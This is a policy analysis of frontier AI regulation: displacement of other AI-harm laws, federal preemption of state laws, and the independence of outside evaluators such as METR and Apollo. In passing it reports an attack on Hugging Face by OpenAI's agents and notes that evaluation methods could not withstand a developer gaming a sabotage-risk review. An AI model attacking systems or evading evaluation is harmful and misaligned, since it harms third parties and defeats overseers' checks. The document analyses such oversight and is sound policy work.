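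The cost of matching a given level of capability also falls quickly, even as the cost of staying at the frontier rises. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. If a model costs $1 billion to train today, an equally capable one might cost $100 million next year, which many more companies could afford. He warns that a fixed threshold will therefore eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models. This would protect later entrants, but it could also leave a small company's dangerous model uncovered.

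High training costs make an antitrust waiver more worrying. If anyone could build a frontier model, a newcomer would soon outdo companies that had agreed to hold back their best work. But when an attempt costs a billion dollars, few will try, so customers depend on the existing leaders to compete with one another.

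## Do frontier rules displace rules on other harms?

A frontier law that keeps nobody out of the market could still do harm by displacing other laws. This displacement claim has two forms, one about lawmakers' attention and the other about federal preemption of state laws.

### The distraction argument

In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking laboratories to pause, four researchers who had warned about large language models in 2021 wrote a reply. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored harms that companies were already causing, which they listed as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. *Confronting Tech Power*, a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group, raised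 a related concern. It treated the dominance of a few technology companies as the central problem of AI policy.

Both groups wanted governments to regulate model developers. Gebru and her co-authors asked for rules requiring companies to document their training data and disclose synthetic media. That April, AI Now published a brief urging the EU to put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. They disagreed with the pause letter about which harms justified such rules.

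The complaint reached a wider public just before the Bletchley summit, when more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Rishi Sunak. They said the summit had shut out the people AI affected most, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers judged by their postcode, and had concentrated on remote dangers from "frontier" systems. They also objected that the companies building those systems were helping to shape the rules.

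Establishment bodies made the same charge. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes and disputes it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The peers added that catastrophe was unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

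*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from the harms AI causes today. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction too. More investment also need not reduce attention to harm, since a fast-growing industry gives regulators more to examine. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

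Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use safety practices, such as testing their own models, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. If they are right, safety work can displace binding rules of every kind, including those on catastrophe. The White House commitments of July 2023 fit this argument well. The state laws fit it less well because they are binding, but California still lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, which is close to what Yew and Judge describe.

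### What people worry about after reading of catastrophe

The best-known test of the distraction argument comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- Study 1, in February 2024, with 3,000 Americans;
- Study 2, in May 2024, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons;
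- Study 3, in June 2024, with 4,800 Americans.

They assigned one group of participants to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another to read about its immediate harms, and a third to read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

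The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed these ratings, in points. An asterisk marks an effect that remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance, and with so many, a few will look significant by chance.)

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
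| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, scale of 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only one figure in the lower three rows shows the fall expected if the headlines had distracted people. It is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the larger Study 3, whose figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so the true effect is unlikely to be a fall as large as the one in Study 2. People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

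These results are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can give both kinds of harm high ratings, while a committee with limited time has to choose which bills to hear. The first two studies also made participants choose between outcomes by ranking them, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and distribute funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

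Researchers' attention is easier to measure. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the documents that seven leading AI developers published with their models, and the titles and abstracts of papers at major AI conferences, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and false information remained the main safety topics in the papers. Malicious uses, including cyberattacks and weapons, came third with far fewer papers, although developers had given them more attention in the last two years. Chalkidis and Søgaard did not include loss of control among the topics they compared, so the search cannot show how much attention it attracted. Harm to people's thinking or mental health, such as addiction to chatbots, was neglected. Only 10 of 18,000 conference papers dealt with it in 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for this, including companies' commercial incentives and the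 difficulty of measuring such harms, but they do not include competition from catastrophic risk.

### What state legislatures passed

If frontier bills crowded out other bills, the effect should be visible in the states, where almost all American AI legislation has passed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025 and 131 that became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA wants Congress to replace the "patchwork" of state laws, so it has no reason to undercount.

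Only one of the 131 new laws concerned frontier models. It was California's SB 53, the only state frontier law in existence when CCIA published its analysis in November 2025. New York's RAISE Act became law the following month. The share of frontier bills among all bills introduced is harder to establish, but it would have taken 57 to reach even 5 per cent.

The rest covered subjects including algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, data privacy and consumer protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). States have continued to legislate on such subjects since. In May 2026, the same month Illinois legislators passed their frontier bill, Connecticut passed SB 5, which regulates AI in employment, consumer services and platforms for young people. Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

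Counting laws gives a law on one kind of deepfake the same weight as a law on every automated hiring decision, so a count could hide the loss of a few important bills. In California in 2025, two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier bill, he signed SB 243 on companion chatbots and vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. In his veto message he objected that SB 7 was too broad and did not argue that the state had already dealt with AI. He may have had other reasons, but the chatbot law shows that he was still willing to regulate AI after signing a frontier bill.

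The clearest defeat for a law on present harms happened in a state with no frontier law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was a broad measure against discrimination by automated systems. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Opponents of that law attacked it directly and did not need a frontier bill to distract anyone. (The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk uses, while the frontier tier stayed on schedule, is more awkward for defenders.)

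### Which state laws each federal text would override

In Washington the argument has mostly been about preemption. The table sets out what each federal text would do to state laws.

| Text | State laws it would override | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium | Almost any law that restricts or regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 |
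| Executive Order 14365 | None directly; it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withholds some broadband grants from states with "onerous" ones | President Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 |
| White House framework | None directly; it asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Published on 20 March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years: California's SB 53, AB 2013 and part of SB 942, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Discussion draft of 4 June 2026 |
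| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | New duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports; its sponsors aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Bill of 23 July 2026 |
| Trahan's revised outline | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Published on 19 November 2026; full text still to come |

The moratorium was the broadest of these. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the moratorium's supporters had cut it from ten years to five as a compromise before the Senate removed it. It would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law on discrimination, and it contained no federal rules, on frontier models or anything else, to replace the state ones. Efforts to override state AI laws therefore began before there was any federal frontier bill that could have served as a pretext.

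The executive branch has no general power to repeal state laws, so it uses its documents to pressure states. The executive order puts at stake federal broadband funding that does not go to building networks. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, has argued at each step that only Congress can override state laws. The administration's main target here was a law on discrimination, and it offered no frontier statute in exchange.

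### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first serious attempt to combine frontier rules with preemption of state law. Their Great American AI Act would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed outside verifiers. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models.

In a Q&A, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) distinguished state laws that the draft would "federalize" from those it would preempt. The office put the three frontier laws in the first group, because federal duties of the same kind would replace them, and California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942 in the second. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill's text made no such distinction.

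AB 2013 is the best example of displacement. It requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, which can help a novelist or illustrator find out whether a company used their work. The Future of Privacy Forum's description of the federal transparency reports covers a model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments but doesn't mention a summary of training data. California would have lost a law unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the frontier rules would not have made up for the loss. The affected part of SB 942 concerns marking AI-generated content.

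Courts would have decided whether the draft displaced some other state laws. The draft protected laws of general application and laws on the use of AI after release, but many state laws regulate both use and development. In Future of Privacy Forum's example, a state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a requirement to train or test the model differently before release might count as regulating development.

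Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, as saying the bill traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return". This overstates both what the bill gave up and how little it offered. The draft expressly preserved most laws of that kind. It also offered some new protection against a present harm by requiring employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Her concern about future laws is stronger, because companies could have used the unclear boundary to challenge them. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a joint letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

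People worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both objected to the draft's preemption clause. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, among the draft's supporters. Critics of the clause included the consumer group Public Citizen, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and organisations that campaign on AI safety. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called overriding state laws a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed the preemption clause.

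These alliances suggest how displacement could happen. Technology companies in general want one national standard, and safety advocates want federal duties on frontier developers. A bill that overrides the state laws and imposes those duties can attract votes that neither side could win alone. This could happen even if frontier rules don't distract anyone from other harms. Many safety advocates refused the bargain in June, but a sponsor who needs a majority still has reason to offer it.

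### What Section 9(b) would reach

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that 11 bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, though none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier rules became their own bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). None of its nine sections deals with layoffs, so Congress could now pass the rules on catastrophe without that protection for workers.

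The preemption clause became much narrower. According to the bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks;
- assessment of that work by outside auditors or evaluators;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

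States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and control their own AI purchases. On this wording, AB 2013 would survive, because a summary of training data to help copyright holders does not concern catastrophic risk. The rules on marking AI-generated content would survive for the same reason. California's whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside all three areas. Unlike the June draft, Section 9 has no expiry date, so any state laws it overrode would stay overridden until Congress acted again.

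The section does not define "new." It could refer to state duties that go beyond the federal ones, or to duties that a state creates after the federal law passes. Under the second reading, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might all remain in force. According to the official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause targets those three statutes, but a court could give more weight to the clause's wording than to the summary.

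Another flaw in Section 9(b) is that it could block state rules for developers the federal duties don't cover. Those duties apply only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the section defines "artificial intelligence developer" as any entity that builds or owns an AI model. Suppose a state wants the maker of a small hiring model to report failures of its safeguards to a regulator. The third area includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation", even one with no link to catastrophe. If a court counted the safeguards as safety mitigations, the state could not impose the duty, and no federal duty would apply because the model is too small.

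A court might avoid this result by relying on the heading, which refers to "frontier AI incident reporting". The sponsors' summary also describes the clause as matching the functions the federal law would perform. The sponsors could remove the doubt by limiting Section 9(b) to developers who have duties under the federal law.

The clause may block fewer state laws than companies would like. Read literally, Section 9(b) would still let states ban the release of dangerous models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. A developer could still argue in court that the ban conflicted with the federal law as a whole.

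Trahan's November outline would change the clause to floor preemption. If the federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour limit, but a state could not keep a 30-day limit. The change would remove most of the threat to existing laws and give companies much less of the uniformity they wanted from a federal statute.

State and federal laws will be harder to compare when each is stricter in a different way. For example, the federal bill as introduced would require audits of some companies whose revenue is too low for Illinois to require them. If the federal auditors examined less than the Illinois ones, neither law would clearly be more protective, and someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

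### Utah's frontier bill

The White House called a modest frontier bill from a friendly state 'unfixable', although officials who favoured frontier rules as a harmless substitute for broader regulation should have welcomed it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives who used to work at Google, introduced the bill, HB 286, in 2026. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

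The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. It also addressed a present harm, since large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

On 12 February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had unanimously backed the bill, but it died in the Senate. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to reintroduce it next session. He would do so as a state senator, having beaten an incumbent of his own party 69.5 to 30.5 per cent in the June primary.

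The administration thus opposed a frontier law in Utah and a discrimination law in Colorado within a few months. This counts against the theory that it was promoting one kind of regulation to prevent the other. It may have objected to HB 286 mainly because a state was making the rules. But Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has also been sceptical of strict federal requirements on AI companies.

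HB 286 also shows that legislators can put catastrophic risk and child safety in one bill. Section 9(b) as introduced would override most of HB 286's transparency and incident duties, but its exception for minors would probably leave the child protection plan in place. Fiefia himself supported a similar division at a panel in December, saying that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

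### Necessary but incomplete

Even if frontier laws displace nothing, they leave much unregulated. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" for the market and social problems those companies exploit and worsen. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, using cloud services that a few large companies control. People reach the models through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never passed adequate rules for most of these markets.

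They compare the result to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. Privacy law is their main example. In 1973 a federal advisory committee recommended that people should be able to see and correct records about themselves, and that organisations should use data only for the purpose they collected it for. Congress applied these principles to federal agencies the next year, but not to companies. It then legislated one industry or scandal at a time. For example, it protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. It still has not passed a general privacy law.

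This history weakens the claim that displacement explains the present gaps, which are decades older than frontier regulation. It is also a reason to worry about the future, because Congress has often answered an alarming event with a narrow law and then failed to return to the wider problem. A frontier statute passed in response to the summer's hacking incidents could follow the same pattern, even if it overrode no state law.

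Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. The agency would deal with the harms that frontier laws omit, but creating it would need much wider agreement than passing the FRONTIER Act. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time.

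## Are the evaluators and advocacy groups independent of the companies?

Frontier rules rely on outside experts to advise lawmakers and check developers. Illinois will require independent audits, and the federal FRONTIER Act would create licensed evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, says his organisation helped draft that bill, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If such experts depended on AI companies, the industry could influence both the rules and their enforcement without lobbying directly.

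*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the evaluators are not independent of the companies. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that test AI models or study how to test them. Bak-Coleman writes that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Its members often rank AI among the gravest dangers.

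Some critics on the right also distrust the evaluators. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticizes METR, the best-known evaluator, for its head's politics and its work with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. But ties to government would, if anything, make an evaluator less dependent on the companies.

### What each kind of tie could distort

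"The same network" can mean several things, and some are much more serious than others.

| Tie | Example | What it could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | Many evaluators, like Anthropic's founders, think AI could cause a catastrophe | Which dangers evaluators look for and which they ignore |
| Shared funder | A philanthropist supports an evaluator and has also invested in a developer | Which questions and criticisms a group pursues |
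| Financial stake | An adviser, or an adviser's spouse, owns shares in a developer | Any advice that could change the value of the shares |
| Payment by the audited firm | Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it | The findings themselves, because a harsh report could cost the evaluator its next contract |

Sharing the companies' beliefs about AI risk is poor evidence that an evaluator or advocacy group depends on them. An engineer can believe that bridges may collapse without being beholden to bridge builders. Shared beliefs can still narrow an evaluator's work, since someone who fears loss of control over AI may never think to test a model for discrimination.

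### The congressional fellows

The best-known accusation about funding dates from October 2023, when Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed the fellows. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

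An Open Philanthropy spokesman said that Horizon's founders initially ran the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows directly, The New American reports. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon says that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

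Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting "its staffers into Congress". That is inaccurate, because a foundation paid the fellows and no AI company did. But his broader objection is sound. A congressional office that gets a free expert on catastrophic risk, and none on workplace surveillance, will probably hear more about catastrophic risk, even if the fellow is fair. This lets a philanthropist shape the agenda, and whether it also lets the industry do so depends on the philanthropist's interests in the companies.

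Congress has passed no frontier law, so the fellows' influence on legislation is hard to find. There is better evidence about President Biden's executive order. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft it, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had also once sat on Horizon's advisory board. So a philanthropically funded think tank had a more direct part in the first American frontier rule than any company is publicly known to have had.

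### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first funding round confirms the investments. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested.

All three men also pay for work on AI safety. Moskovitz does so mainly through Open Philanthropy, Schmidt through the foundation Schmidt Sciences, and Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mostly from his money. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as sources of donations. Bak-Coleman's pattern therefore holds for METR, because investors in a company it evaluates have helped fund METR. METR also lists donors with no obvious link to AI companies, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and does not say how much each donor gave.

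Bak-Coleman expects his critics to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, as Forbes reports Moskovitz and Tuna have done. This removes the personal profit, but a charity that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. No published evidence shows a donor asking an evaluator for a favourable finding. Donors' choices about what to fund are a more likely source of distortion. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complains that many effective altruist institutions will not pay for public campaigning because it might reduce their influence.

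The closest tie between the foundation and the companies was the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, to Daniela Amodei. In 2017 the foundation gave OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In its public notice of the grant, the foundation disclosed that he was engaged to Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Daniela is its president.

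Karnofsky was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it began funding the Horizon fellows in 2022. He later wrote that his wife did not plan to give up all her equity, partly because it carried important voting rights. He now works at Anthropic himself. He may well have acted on sincere convictions he held long before Anthropic existed. But his family stood to gain or lose a great deal from the rules his foundation's grantees were advising lawmakers on, a conflict of interest that disclosure did not remove.

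### METR's money, access and staff

METR's funding rules are stricter than most of its critics imply. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office. CNBC reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. CNBC also reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

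METR accepts large quantities of free tokens for using the companies' models. It also needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models and read internal records. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this access without breaking any financial rule. Access probably puts more pressure on METR than money does.

Personal ties are also a problem in such a small field. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. But only about two weeks separated METR's report from the news of his appointment, so it matters when OpenAI first approached him, and METR's reply does not establish that. Curi also reported that an Anthropic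 employee had recently moved to METR.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Marriage to a board member of the company under investigation would probably fail this test, while a former job there might pass if the employee has no shares left. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole network of donors and careers, and thinks the public would not trust it.

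### Groups that opposed the companies

The network's members have often caused the companies trouble, which is evidence against the idea that the network serves them. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023, according to the foundation's grants database. The center's political arm then co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta fought and Anthropic persuaded legislators to weaken. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, two years after leading the investment in Anthropic.

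People with career ties to a company can also become its opponents. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked for an effective altruist funder and now runs the evaluator Guidelight. In April 2025, Hedley was among those who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from converting into a for-profit company.

METR's public reviews are less combative. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, and admitted that it had to take many of the company's answers on trust and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The evaluators as a group later argued in an open letter that an evaluator working inside a developer should have no other significant business with it. This position was awkward for Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI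 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, Anthropic's first choice for that role, had been running a joint business group with the company since December 2025.

These cases refute the idea that the companies control the advocacy groups. They are weaker evidence that evaluators are independent, because evaluators, unlike campaigners, need developers' cooperation.

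### Evaluators with desks at the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and finds that even the best current assessments of AI lack such access. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to have it.

Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and internal access at Anthropic, roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms:

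- customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits;
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions;
- METR can object to a redaction in public without revealing what it covers.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. Some evaluators have weaker rights than others. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs approval to publish. The same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

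Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not obviously meet this standard, because Anthropic pays it directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation. This investment gives Accenture a large stake in keeping the relationship, though The American Conservative was wrong to imply that it is a $1 billion fee. Anthropic thinks that in the long run the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

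OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

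The rule on conversations matters more because of an earlier dispute. OpenAI had fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators cannot learn much from them, whoever is right about the firings.

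Apollo also differs from METR on payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and no one with a financial interest in a company may work on that company's evaluation. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but Apollo would still lose income if a dissatisfied client went elsewhere.

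### Who pays, appoints and dismisses

The alternatives to voluntary embedding differ mainly in how much power they leave with the developer. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private non-profit funded mainly by its members' fees. But federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. The table is based on the assumption that an AI body would copy these features.

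| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who appoints it | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic, by ending its access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Body modelled on FINRA | Developers, through compulsory fees | The body | The body |
| Private evaluators under California's laws | Developers that choose to hire one | The developer | The developer, though the state decides who qualifies |
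| Licensed evaluators under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer, from a federal list | The developer, though the government controls the licence |
| Government testing institute | Taxpayers | The government | The government |

An AI body would not work like FINRA if membership were voluntary and no government agency oversaw it. A developer could resign when it disliked a decision, and the largest members would pay most of the budget. Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act's evaluators on the grounds that they would be outside the laboratories and would grow into a profession with its own auditors and insurers.

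Under a licensing system, a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator. Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing prevents this only if officials check the evaluators' work and withdraw licences from the lax ones.

Government institutes take no payment from developers. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models and helps to fund METR. But public money does not guarantee access, since companies can refuse to cooperate where no law compels them. The politicians who oversee an institute may also want to favour or punish a particular company. Career ties to developers remain too. Christiano worked at OpenAI, then was head of AI safety at the US government's institute, and later took a seat on the OpenAI foundation's board.

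### Monitoring without penalties

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that embedded evaluators are not regulation, because they cannot punish anyone. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom governments place inside large banks. Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, responds that those supervisors are effective only because the law requires them and the banks fear heavy fines. He also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and he expects that evaluators who sit beside people earning five times as much for the same work will eventually apply to join them.

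Karpf is right about the voluntary agreements, since Anthropic could end METR's access at any time without being fined. The state laws change this somewhat. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the Attorney General could learn of the breach from an evaluator's published report. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford the fine, but perhaps not the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow.

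He is less fair to Amodei, whom he accuses of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei wrote in his November essay, as quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he has asked for regulators with the power to stop a model.

Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. The comparison supports his worry about money better than his faith in government force. US law required Enron to have an independent audit and set penalties for false accounts, yet Andersen's auditing still failed. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An evaluator can therefore be too dependent on its client to use the legal power it has.

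### Safeguards that already exist elsewhere

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and several of its rules would fit AI evaluators:

- auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit;
- the partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years;
- an audit firm cannot audit a company for a year after a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job there;
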